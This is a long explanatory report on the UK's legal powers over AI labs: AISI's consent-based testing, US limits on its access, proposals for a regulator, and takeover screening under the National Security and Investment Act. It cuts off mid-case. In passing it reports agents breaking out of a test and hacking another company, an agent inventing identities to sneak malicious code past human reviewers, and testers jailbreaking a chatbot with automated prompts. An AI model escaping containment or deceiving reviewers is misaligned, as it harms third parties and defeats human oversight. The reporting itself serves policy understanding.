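# UK legal powers over AI labs, short of emergency law

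## British powers, and what AI labs have in Britain

The United Kingdom has no law designed to stop a frontier AI model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability so far. But Parliament has, for other reasons, given ministers and regulators powers over companies to screen takeovers, secure computer networks, manage the electricity supply, protect telecommunications and personal data, police online services and restrain dominant firms. Some of these powers can apply to an AI lab, a company that develops advanced AI models, even if its owners and computers are abroad. They matter when a minister believes that a lab operating in Britain is about to do something dangerous and asks what the government can lawfully order today.

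Politicians disagree about whether Britain's existing powers are good enough. In September 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an emergency "kill switch" as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, or Cyber Bill. He argued that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown". The government refused, saying that blocking a model in Britain would not prevent its development or misuse elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026). In November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British law. For now much depends on persuasion. When the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, became worried about the pace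 of AI research in late 2026, he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and asked AI companies to be open about the risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but they were free to decline.

### What makes an order lawful

A minister can tell a private company what to do only with authority from an Act of Parliament, regulations made under one, or the few prerogative powers that the Crown still holds without statute. *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), the Government Legal Department's handbook for civil servants, puts this requirement first in its checklist for any decision. An order made without such authority is *ultra vires* (beyond the powers), even if it was made with good intentions.

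When a minister uses a power, it must be for the purpose for which Parliament gave it. Some statutes list their purposes, and where one does not, judges infer them from the scheme of the Act. In *Trafford v Blackpool Borough Council* (2014), a council with a wide power to dispose of its land refused to consider a new tenancy for a law firm because the firm had brought injury claims against it. The High Court quashed the refusal because the council was using a property power to punish someone who had done nothing unlawful.

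With AI, a mixed motive is the more likely problem. Suppose a minister wants to stop a training run for fear that people will lose control of the resulting model, and officials notice that the data centre involved has poor cyber security. The Government Legal Department describes two approaches courts take to mixed motives. Usually they look for the dominant purpose and uphold the order if the statute permits that purpose, even if the government also benefits in another way. Alternatively, they ask whether the unauthorised purpose significantly influenced the decision, and quash it if so. A security order that the minister would have made anyway should survive either approach. An order that uses the security defect as a pretext would probably fail under both, and leaving the real reason out of the published justification is risky. In *R (Evans) v Lord Chancellor* (2011), the government restricted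 legal aid for some public-interest claims. In its consultation, it cited limited funds but did not mention the Ministry of Defence's concern about losing cases over military action. The High Court found that this concern had improperly affected the decision, and quashed it.

A company that objects to an order can seek judicial review, in which a court decides whether the government acted lawfully. The company must ordinarily apply within three months at most, though several statutes have their own appeals and shorter deadlines. It can ask the court to suspend the order in the meantime. The court will consider whether the procedure was fair, which generally means that the company had a chance to respond, and whether the decision was rational. The rationality test favours the government, because judges intervene only when no reasonable decision-maker could have reached the result. They are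 even more reluctant to intervene when the decision rests on technical expertise or political judgement. The minister does not have to read every paper. In 2005 the Court of Appeal upheld a ban on a herbal substance although the minister had seen only a summary of a leading expert's objections, because the summary covered the material points.

If the company wins, the court will usually quash the order and send the decision back to the minister. The minister can then lawfully make the same order again, if the training run has not finished by then.

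Proportionality is a stricter test that applies where an order interferes with certain rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects companies' property as well as people's liberties. A court asks whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether something less intrusive would have worked, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. The Supreme Court's 2013 decision in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* shows how an order against a single lab could fail. The Treasury had directed the British financial sector to stop dealing with one Iranian bank because its services might help Iran's nuclear programme. The court set the direction aside because the Treasury had given the bank no chance to respond beforehand and could not justify singling it out for a risk that other Iranian banks shared.

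Most official warnings about AI are also about the whole field. Burnham told MPs that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models by agreement, believes but is not certain that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). That is a reason to legislate, but it gives little support for an order against one company's next model. For such an order, officials would want test results, incident reports or internal documents about that model.

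Separately, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament, including bans on specified activities. They can do this only to deal with an urgent threat of serious damage to human welfare, to the environment, or to security from war or terrorism, and only where existing powers would be too slow, uncertain or weak. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament if both Houses have not approved them.

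### Companies and conduct abroad

Whether UK legal powers reach a foreign AI lab depends largely on which company in the group receives the order and on the words of the statute. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, but it oversimplified the law by describing those firms as outside the UK's jurisdictional reach.

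Courts start by presuming that Parliament does not intend its Acts to apply abroad. The presumption rests on international law and on comity, the respect that states owe to one another's authority. The leading modern example is the UK Supreme Court's *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021). The Serious Fraud Office, which had a statutory power to demand documents, was investigating the British subsidiary of KBR, Inc, an American company. The parent held some of the documents it wanted in the United States, so officials handed a notice to a KBR executive at a meeting in London. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the power did not extend to the parent's documents abroad. It rejected a lower court's view that a "sufficient connection" with Britain was enough, because adopting that test would rewrite the statute. It also rejected the argument that Parliament must have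 meant the power to reach abroad because serious fraud often crosses borders. A minister who argued that an ordinary British statute must have global reach because AI is a global technology would face the same objection.

The UK Supreme Court did accept that the Serious Fraud Office could use the same power to make a British company produce documents it held overseas. By analogy, an order to a lab's London subsidiary might cover work that the subsidiary controls on servers abroad, but it could not make the subsidiary hand over something that only its parent controls. The law is less certain for a foreign parent that itself trades in Britain, because the court relied on the fact that KBR, Inc had never done so.

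Parliament can displace the presumption, usually with express words, as in the Online Safety Act and data protection law. The government tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Bill on 19 October 2026 (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*), and this may add more such wording. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the amendment, Smith (2026) reads it as giving ministers powers over AI companies anywhere in the world. Express words make the order lawful, but British officials cannot enter a data centre in Texas to enforce it, and a foreign lab with nothing to lose in Britain can ignore it.

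Copyright is an example of a law that applies only inside Britain. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed in autumn 2026 that copyright already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this overstated, because a developer that copies works without a licence risks being sued by their owners but is not banned from training (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). The most relevant court case did not test even this civil liability. Getty Images sued Stability AI over the training of an image generator, but dropped that part of its claim after accepting that it had no evidence of training in Britain.

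### Where an order could take effect

A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that turns data into a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. To stop a training run, the government needs power over either the company in charge or the compute, meaning the chips and data centres.

The next stage is internal use, when the lab tests the model and puts it to work before any customer sees it. This stage can itself be dangerous. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer) broke out of a test at OpenAI and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A power that begins only when the public can use a product would have come too late. Miller's *Cyber security* connects the episode with the new AI clause in the Cyber Bill.

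A lab can release a model by offering access through an app or a paid connection while keeping the weights to itself, or by publishing the weights. If it keeps the weights, it can withdraw the model later, and a regulator can demand changes or seek to have the service cut off while it is running. Once the weights are published, nobody can reliably recall the copies, so an order against publication has to arrive beforehand.

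British policy leans towards these later stages. Narayan told the Commons in May 2026 that the government was ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use", in an exchange reported by Westminster Brief, a parliamentary monitoring service. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds answered that AISI's pre-release testing had not stopped xAI's model Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The Commons committee wants a new regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing as well as block deployment and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

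At any stage, an order needs something in Britain to act on. A British company can receive a notice and pay a fine, and an order to it governs what its staff do at work. Inspectors can visit premises. Orders to data centres can give some control over computation, but the operator is often a different company from the lab, so it may know very little about the model. Data protection law can apply when a lab uses the personal data of people in Britain, even if the training happens elsewhere. If a lab has neither staff nor machines in the country, an order can act only on its British users and the revenue from them.

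That last form of leverage is weaker than it looks, because a lab can leave Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that 7 per cent of model releases reached Britain later than the United States, or not at all. In such cases, Britain loses a model that remains available to the rest of the world.

The main labs have very different things at stake:

| Lab | Company, people and users in Britain | Computing |
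|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Headquarters in London; Google has owned it since 2014 | Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, Hertfordshire, in September 2025 |
| OpenAI | Announced a London office, its first abroad, in June 2023 | Announced "Stargate UK" with the chip maker Nvidia and the cloud company Nscale in September 2025 |
| Anthropic | London office; signed a memorandum of understanding with the government in February 2025 | Rents much of its compute from cloud companies |
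| Meta | London offices; said in September 2024 that it would train AI on British adults' public posts | Its own European data centres in 2025 were in Ireland, Denmark and Sweden |
| Microsoft | Announced a London hub for its Microsoft AI division in April 2024 | Has run British cloud data centres since 2016; announced a supercomputer at Loughton, Essex, in September 2025 |
| xAI | Offers Grok to British users through the social network X; the data protection regulator began investigating it in February 2026 | Main training site in Memphis, Tennessee |

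An announced data centre may open late or never, and a lab that rents compute can move its work between countries. So an official would have to find out where a particular training run is taking place before drafting anything. AISI cannot compel a lab to answer.

### The seven families of power

Ministers can themselves use the first four families of powers in the table below. The other three belong to regulators, namely the Information Commission, the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner's Office on 30 September 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026). Ministers can send these regulators evidence, but the regulators must reach their own decisions under their own statutes. The Cyber Bill was still before Parliament in late October 2026, so its entry includes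 powers that depend on its becoming law.

| Family and main law | Who holds the power | Whom it binds | Stage it could touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment screening: National Security and Investment Act 2021 | A minister | Parties to a deal that gives someone control over a company or asset | Any stage, if there is a qualifying deal |
| Cyber security: Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 and the Cyber Bill | A minister and sector regulators | Essential services; under the Bill, also data centres and important suppliers | Training and use in British data centres; inquiries after incidents with AI agents |
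| Electricity: Electricity Act 1989 and other energy law | A minister | The electricity industry and, in some cases, its customers | Training and use in British data centres |
| Telecommunications: Communications Act 2003 | A minister, with Ofcom | Providers of public networks and services | Continued service, through the networks that carry it |
| Data protection: UK General Data Protection Regulation and Data Protection Act 2018 | Information Commission | Organisations that handle personal data, including some abroad | Training, internal use and service, where they involve personal data |
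| Online safety: Online Safety Act 2023 | Ofcom, and the courts for the power to cut off a service | Online services with links to Britain; by court order, firms that supply them with payments, advertising or access | Release and continued service |
| Competition: Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | CMA | Large digital firms that the CMA has designated for a named activity | Release and continued service, within that activity |

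## Examining a model by consent: the AI Security Institute

The evidence for an order against a particular model would most likely come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament set it up. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented the plan in the department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed it in February 2025 to reflect its work on threats such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks, according to his written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025).

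AISI is legally a team inside a government department. A department can hire scientists, rent computers and sign contracts without a statute, as anyone can, but Parliament has never given AISI the authority needed to give orders to companies. Ministers can also move, shrink or close AISI without asking Parliament. By September 2026, Narayan, the AI minister, belonged to both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but in December AISI's website still named the old department.

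The lack of a statute also weakens Parliament's oversight of AISI. An Act that creates a regulator usually sets out how the regulator must account for itself. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, Byrne (2026) complained that his Commons committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited until September for an answer. AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away.

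It is well funded, with £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion.

### How a test works

The institute tests models by agreement with their developers. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to submit new models to the institute, and some labs have since made their own arrangements, such as Anthropic's memorandum of understanding. Such a memorandum records what both sides intend, and courts do not normally enforce it.

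The Bletchley promise soon looked weak. In 2024 Politico reported that AISI could not get some developers' models, and the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised the matter in a report that Computer Weekly covered. In a statement on Wired-Gov, the committee asked the next government to name any developer that refused. Ministers have not disclosed this information, so a lab can refuse without the public finding out. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Narayan's reply that the government does not give a running commentary on the models being tested.

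A lab that agrees to testing may give the AI Security Institute (AISI) a version of its model that ordinary customers never get. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, describes tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The models had to find a way into a practice company network whose designers had planted no weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded. A test like this shows what a model could do if someone stole the weights or defeated the safeguards, but it doesn't show how the public version behaves.

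Other tests attack the safeguards. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, The Indian Express' republication of a New York Times article, describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct requests, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and a method. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

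AISI then shares its results with the lab, which tries to fix any problems and reports back. It also works with the national security agencies and publishes research. By October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to an answer by Narayan in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, but kept it from the public for fear that the model could exploit security flaws around the world. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days later.

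If AISI thinks a model is too dangerous to release and the lab disagrees, the lab decides. No independent body settles disagreements about what a test proves, either. In August 2026 AISI said that during a routine test an Anthropic agent had studied real people's profiles and invented online identities to try to get malicious code past human reviewers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The reviewers stopped it. Anthropic objected that AISI had disabled the normal safeguards and that the test did not reflect its standard models. OpenAI, whose Sol model AISI had also criticised, said the conditions did not represent everyday use, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*. AISI answered that it routinely tested models in this way.

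Unless AISI has promised confidentiality, it can probably publish over a lab's objections, but the lab can then refuse to share its next model. There is little public evidence that labs retaliate like this. After the August dispute, OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release. Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model from AISI, but also from everyone else outside the United States.

AISI cannot demand a lab's internal documents, question its engineers, fine it or delay a release. In October 2026 Narayan told labs that "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, but he could only ask them to comply. If ministers used an alarming test result to justify an order under another statute against the lab that volunteered the model, other labs would have a reason to be more guarded.

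### The American interruption of 2026

Events in 2026 showed that AISI needed the American government's consent as well as the labs'. In June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to offer their most capable models to the US government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. On 12 June his administration ordered Anthropic, under export controls, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. Anthropic responded by disabling Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a debate four days later in which a British minister told the Lords that AISI had been among a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release.

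Anthropic left AISI out of testing before it launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this had never happened before with an Anthropic release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the exclusion in a letter to Byrne and wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official said the policy applied to every new frontier model because "they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official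 confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

How much access AISI lost is less certain. De Zoete's letter settles the question for Mythos 5.1. For the models launched on 22 September, there is good evidence of an American request, but neither company publicly confirmed complying. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss either, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, a Reuters report published in The Indian Express.

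On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports him saying that the government had spent weeks working with Washington and the labs to "retain" access, including at the United Nations and at a royal gathering of AI developers in Scotland. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* relays a Telegraph report that the White House reversed its ban after Narayan lobbied for the reversal. But the only model he named was Google's, and the September request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's December report is better evidence that OpenAI is cooperating, because it covers a newer model with the cyber safeguards removed.

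Nobody has published a lasting American commitment. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, Narayan said that a country that relies on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A British law requiring labs to share their models would only partly solve this problem. It might have helped in September, when the White House made a request, because the labs could have replied that British law required them to share. In June, however, the administration issued an export control order, and a conflicting British law would not excuse an American company from obeying it. Britain would also need jurisdiction over the lab. A law that applied only to models offered in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to American organisations.

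### The promised statute

Labour ministers originally planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. The new government promised this in its reply to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's 2024 report, and said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

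The stated aim of that second promise was only to strengthen AISI's *voluntary* work with developers. An Act can establish a body and protect its independence without giving it power over anyone. The binding rules, by contrast, might have changed what labs had to do. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, press reports suggested that the planned bill would make labs' existing safety commitments enforceable and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

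Ministers then became vaguer. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, but did not say yes or no (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A week later Twycross (2025), a minister writing to another peer, said the government was still "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation". In October Baroness Lloyd of Effra was asked about giving AISI binding regulatory functions. Her reply, also on Parallel Parliament, again relied on existing regulators and made no commitment.

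By August 2026 the promise had weakened to a possibility, with Narayan telling Reuters that he would consider regulation to force testing before release if it became the right way to protect the public, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In his October speech he said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, responded that he had offered no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. The government has since tabled its AI amendment to the Cyber Bill, but AISI itself still has no statute.

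### Proposals for a regulator

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in British law in a report published on 18 November 2026. Besides the missing power to halt deployment, two matter most to a minister who wants to stop a model. AISI has no legal right to examine the model, and the law does too little to control training and internal use or to make labs contain a model while they test it. The committee also said voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a lab will act when its own assessment of a model differs from the official one. According to the Society for Computers & Law, developers told the MPs they would not release unsafe models, but each lab judges its models against its own threshold.

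The committee proposes a separate regulator instead of giving AISI these missing powers, and wants a bill to create the regulator in the next parliamentary session. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would provide the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. AISI's scientists could then keep working with labs without having to decide whether to punish them.

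It may be hard to keep AISI separate from the regulator. If the regulator relied on AISI's findings, labs would start to see AISI's scientists as the regulator's investigators. The regulator would therefore need its own right to examine models. Otherwise, a lab could deprive both bodies of evidence by ending its cooperation with AISI.

Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, so a formal response is due around the middle of January 2027. The closest the government has come to responding so far is the Prime Minister's statement to MPs on 30 November, the day Downing Street published a letter to him from the AI Security Institute (2026). Burnham said he wanted humans to stay in control of AI systems, developers to report incidents, independent experts to assess how companies manage risk, and the public to benefit. Some of this overlaps with the committee's proposals.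 But he presented it as the basis for an international agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Domestically, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which consists of MPs and peers, had also called for an AI bill and a new regulator. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, it observed that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block any that pose unacceptable risks. The new regulator would oversee the whole supply chain and could impose sanctions, and riskier systems would face heavier duties. The committee also wants to ban some uses entirely, such as subliminal techniques, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. This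 is a much larger project than a regulator for frontier models, and would probably take longer to legislate for and set up.

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants Parliament to ban the development of superintelligence. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Developing one intentionally or recklessly would be a crime. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. After a conviction, the court would have to confiscate the relevant model weights and normally order their destruction.

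The draft would also affect models far short of superintelligence. It would ban work designed to materially improve a model's ability to hack computers, manipulate people into causing harm, acquire money for resources or develop dangerous technology. A separate offence covers automated AI research, including projects where an AI system influences the methods and no person has approved each major stage in advance. Since better programming skills can also make a model better at hacking, labs and prosecutors would argue over what a training run was designed to do. To help officials find training runs, ministers could make designated suppliers of compute keep a register of their customers and, where known, what the compute is for. The draft still needs work, as one penalty clause refers to the wrong subsection. Its domestic ban targets development within the United Kingdom.

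A private member's bill with the same title has reached Parliament, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Such bills rarely become law without government support. More than 70 MPs and peers have backed calls for a ban, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*.

### The case against compulsion

The government's main argument is that the danger of an AI system depends on how people use it. A model that summarises medical notes raises different problems from one that screens job applicants, and regulators in those fields already know these problems well. Ministers also argue in IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* that regulating by use leaves developers free to experiment.

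Some regulators agree, at least for the harms they handle. In February 2026 officials from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the data protection regulator and Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that they needed money and coordination more than new powers. The Commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair described as equivalent to a 35 per cent cut, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). The regulators preferred a coordinating body to a single powerful AI regulator. But their evidence was mainly about discrimination and other harms to people's rights. They also said they could not refuse approval to a new AI product. Regulating AI by how it is used does little about a model that escapes during a test.

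Another objection is that Britain could lose the access it already has if it resorted to compulsion. In August Narayan said that Britain was the only country outside the United States able to examine almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. When Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, AISI was the only government body outside America to receive it for safety testing. The European Union, which had passed a binding AI Act, did not receive it. This gives the objection some support, but important parts of that Act took effect only in August, so the episode does not show how labs respond to a regulator that can already enforce its demands.

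Legal powers might also change who wants to work at AISI and how labs treat its staff. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI's researchers accept lower salaries than the private sector offers; some of them come for the research. If their notes could become evidence in a case against a lab, they would have to work more like inspectors, and the lab's engineers might consult a lawyer before answering a technical question. A lab under a legal duty might hand over only what the law required. Labs currently give AISI informal help with its tests and tell it how they have fixed faults, and both would be difficult to write into a statute.

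But some labs may resent compulsion less than this argument assumes. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments and conditions under which development should slow or stop. It has a commercial reason to want such rules, since a rich company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a smaller competitor.

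## Finding a transaction to call in under the National Security and Investment Act

Unlike AISI, ministers can demand a lab's documents, question its engineers and issue binding orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (NSI Act). But Parliament wrote the Act to screen takeovers, so a minister must first find a trigger event, which happens when someone gains control of a company or an asset. The minister then sends a call-in notice, which opens a national security assessment of that event. The assessment may end in a final order that blocks the deal, unwinds it or attaches conditions.

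Jonathan Reynolds, the Secretary of State for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, has been responsible for the decisions since July 2026. Burnham moved the Investment Security Unit (ISU), the officials who run the system, from the Cabinet Office to Reynolds's department, according to Mondaq's *Q4 2026* (2026). Under section 1, Reynolds can call in an event if he "reasonably suspects" that it has happened or that people are planning it, and that it "may give rise to a risk to national security". That is a low bar, and the Act does not define national security. He must consider the government's published statement of how it expects to use the power, but the statement does not limit him.

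The acquirer need not be foreign. In the year to March 2026 ministers called in 60 transactions, of which 52 per cent involved investors linked to the UK and 23 per cent involved American investors, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime*.

### Companies and assets

The company that someone gains control of must be a "qualifying entity", which includes any British company or partnership. Under section 7, a foreign company also qualifies if it "carries on activities in the United Kingdom" or "supplies goods or services to persons in the United Kingdom". An American lab with researchers in London meets the first test, and a lab with no British staff can meet the second if people in Britain use its chatbot. This explicit wording overrides the presumption that statutes don't apply abroad. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), the government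 has said it will focus on entities and assets based in the UK, but this policy doesn't change which companies qualify.

Assets can also qualify under section 7, which covers land, movable property, and "ideas, information or techniques which have industrial, commercial or other economic value". The Act's examples include source code, algorithms, databases, trade secrets and software. Model weights are not listed, but the examples are only illustrative, and weights are plainly information with economic value because companies will pay to use them. The same is true of training data and a lab's unpublished know-how.

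Buildings and chips in Britain qualify automatically. Chips abroad qualify only if someone uses them in connection with activities in the UK or with supplying goods or services to people here. The same test applies to intangible assets, wherever the lab stores them. Model weights on a server in Texas could therefore qualify if the lab's London staff work with them or British customers use the model. An experimental model trained and used only in America probably would not qualify.

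### Gaining control

The simplest way to gain control of a company is to buy shares. Under section 8, an investor gains control when its holding rises "from 25% or less to more than 25%", from 50 per cent or less to more than 50 per cent, or from below 75 per cent to 75 per cent or more. An investor that stops at exactly 25 per cent has not crossed the first threshold. An investor that already owns 80 per cent of a lab has no thresholds left to cross, so it can buy the rest without creating a trigger event on this ground.

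The same steps apply to voting rights. An investor also gains control by acquiring enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution governing the company's affairs. A small shareholding could be enough if the lab's constitution gave those shares special votes.

Someone with fewer shares can still gain control if the acquisition enables them "materially to influence the policy of the entity". The Act sets no percentage for this. A cloud company might have such influence if it bought 15 per cent of a lab and received a board seat, particularly if the lab depended on it for compute. The Competition and Markets Authority applies a similar idea when it reviews AI partnerships as mergers. Gaining material influence is a trigger event only the first time, so an investor that already has it can strengthen its position without a new trigger event until it crosses one of the percentage thresholds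 or gains the power to pass or block resolutions.

Control of an asset is much easier to gain. Under section 9, a person need only acquire a right or interest that lets them use the asset, use it more than before, or direct how others use it. "Use" includes altering and destroying the asset. A licence is enough, even if the owner keeps using the asset.

This definition covers transactions that few people would call takeovers. If a lab publishes its weights under an open licence, every business that accepts the licence gains a right to use them, and each acceptance could be a separate trigger event. The Act does not cover a hobbyist who downloads the same file, because it excludes most kinds of asset that individuals acquire for private purposes. Theft of the weights by a foreign intelligence service would be far more alarming, but it is probably not a trigger event, because the service can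 use the weights without acquiring any legal right to them.

Ministers can call in a deal before it closes, including arrangements "in progress or contemplation". This helps when the buyer could copy the asset on the first day. Start-up investors often buy options or loans that convert into shares later. Under section 12, signing such a contract does not by itself prove that a trigger event is in contemplation. Officials must consider all the circumstances, including how likely the investor is to convert.

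### Dates that still count

The Act came into force on 4 January 2022, but ministers can also use it against some earlier deals, back to 12 November 2020. They face two time limits. A call-in notice must go out within six months of the Secretary of State becoming aware of the trigger event, and ordinarily within five years of the event itself. The rules in section 2 for completed deals work out as follows:

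| When the trigger event happened | Last day for a call-in notice |
|---|---|
| Before 12 November 2020 | Too old to call in |
| 12 November 2020 to 3 January 2022, if the Secretary of State knew of it before 4 January 2022 | 3 July 2022 |
| 12 November 2020 to 3 January 2022, if the Secretary of State learned of it later | Six months after learning of it, and no later than 3 January 2027 |
| 4 January 2022 onwards | Six months after learning of it, and no later than five years after the event |
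| 4 January 2022 onwards, if the acquirer needed approval but completed without it | Six months after learning of it, with no five-year limit |

An official interested in an old stake in an AI lab should look at the third row first, because from 4 January 2027 ministers will lose the power to call in anything that happened before the Act commenced. They can call in later deals for longer, and the government has intervened years after closing. It did so when it imposed conditions on the Chinese company 58.com's purchase of the classified-advertising site Gumtree because of the user data Gumtree held, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *UK National Security and Investment Act* (2026).

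Ministers can issue only one call-in notice for each trigger event. If they investigate an investment and clear it, they cannot call it in again even if the lab's next model turns out to be more dangerous. However, if false or misleading information materially affected their decision, they can revoke it and issue a new notice within six months of discovering the falsehood, even if the five years have passed.

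### When the minister becomes "aware"

*R (FTDI Holding Ltd) v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025) was mainly about the six-month limit. FTDI, founded in Glasgow, designs chips for USB connections. On 7 December 2021, four weeks before the Act came into force, a British holding company bought 80.2 per cent of it. Five Chinese investment funds owned the holding company, and a Chinese state-backed private equity firm ran the funds.

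In August 2022 the culture department warned the ISU that a different buyer, a manufacturer called Electric Connector Technology, might be buying FTDI. The ISU's case worker checked Companies House, the public register, and found that the holding company had taken at least 75 per cent of FTDI in December 2021. An official in the culture department read Chinese news reports of the same purchase. Neither pursued it, because both were trying to find out whether Electric Connector Technology was buying FTDI. The ISU closed the case when FTDI reported that its talks with Electric Connector Technology had failed.

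The ISU's director learned on 23 May 2023 that the holding company might have bought FTDI. Officials spent the summer gathering information, and on 20 November they advised Oliver Dowden, then the responsible minister, to call in the deal. The notice went out on 22 November, which was the last possible day if the six months had started on 23 May.

The holding company, which the government later ordered to sell its stake, argued that the time limit had started running in 2022, when officials saw the register and the news reports. The government replied that only Dowden's personal knowledge counted, and he had known nothing until 20 November 2023.

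The High Court ruled on 25 July 2025 that the notice was in time, but it did not accept the government's argument that the time limit depended on the decision-maker's own knowledge. On that reading, a reshuffle could restart the time limit, and nobody could say when it had begun until someone had made a decision. The ISU had also undermined that argument by telling FTDI in a July 2023 letter that the Secretary of State "has become aware" of the purchase, months before Dowden heard of it. The court held that the ISU's knowledge counts as the minister's, even if only a case worker has it. The knowledge of officials in other departments does not count until they pass it on.

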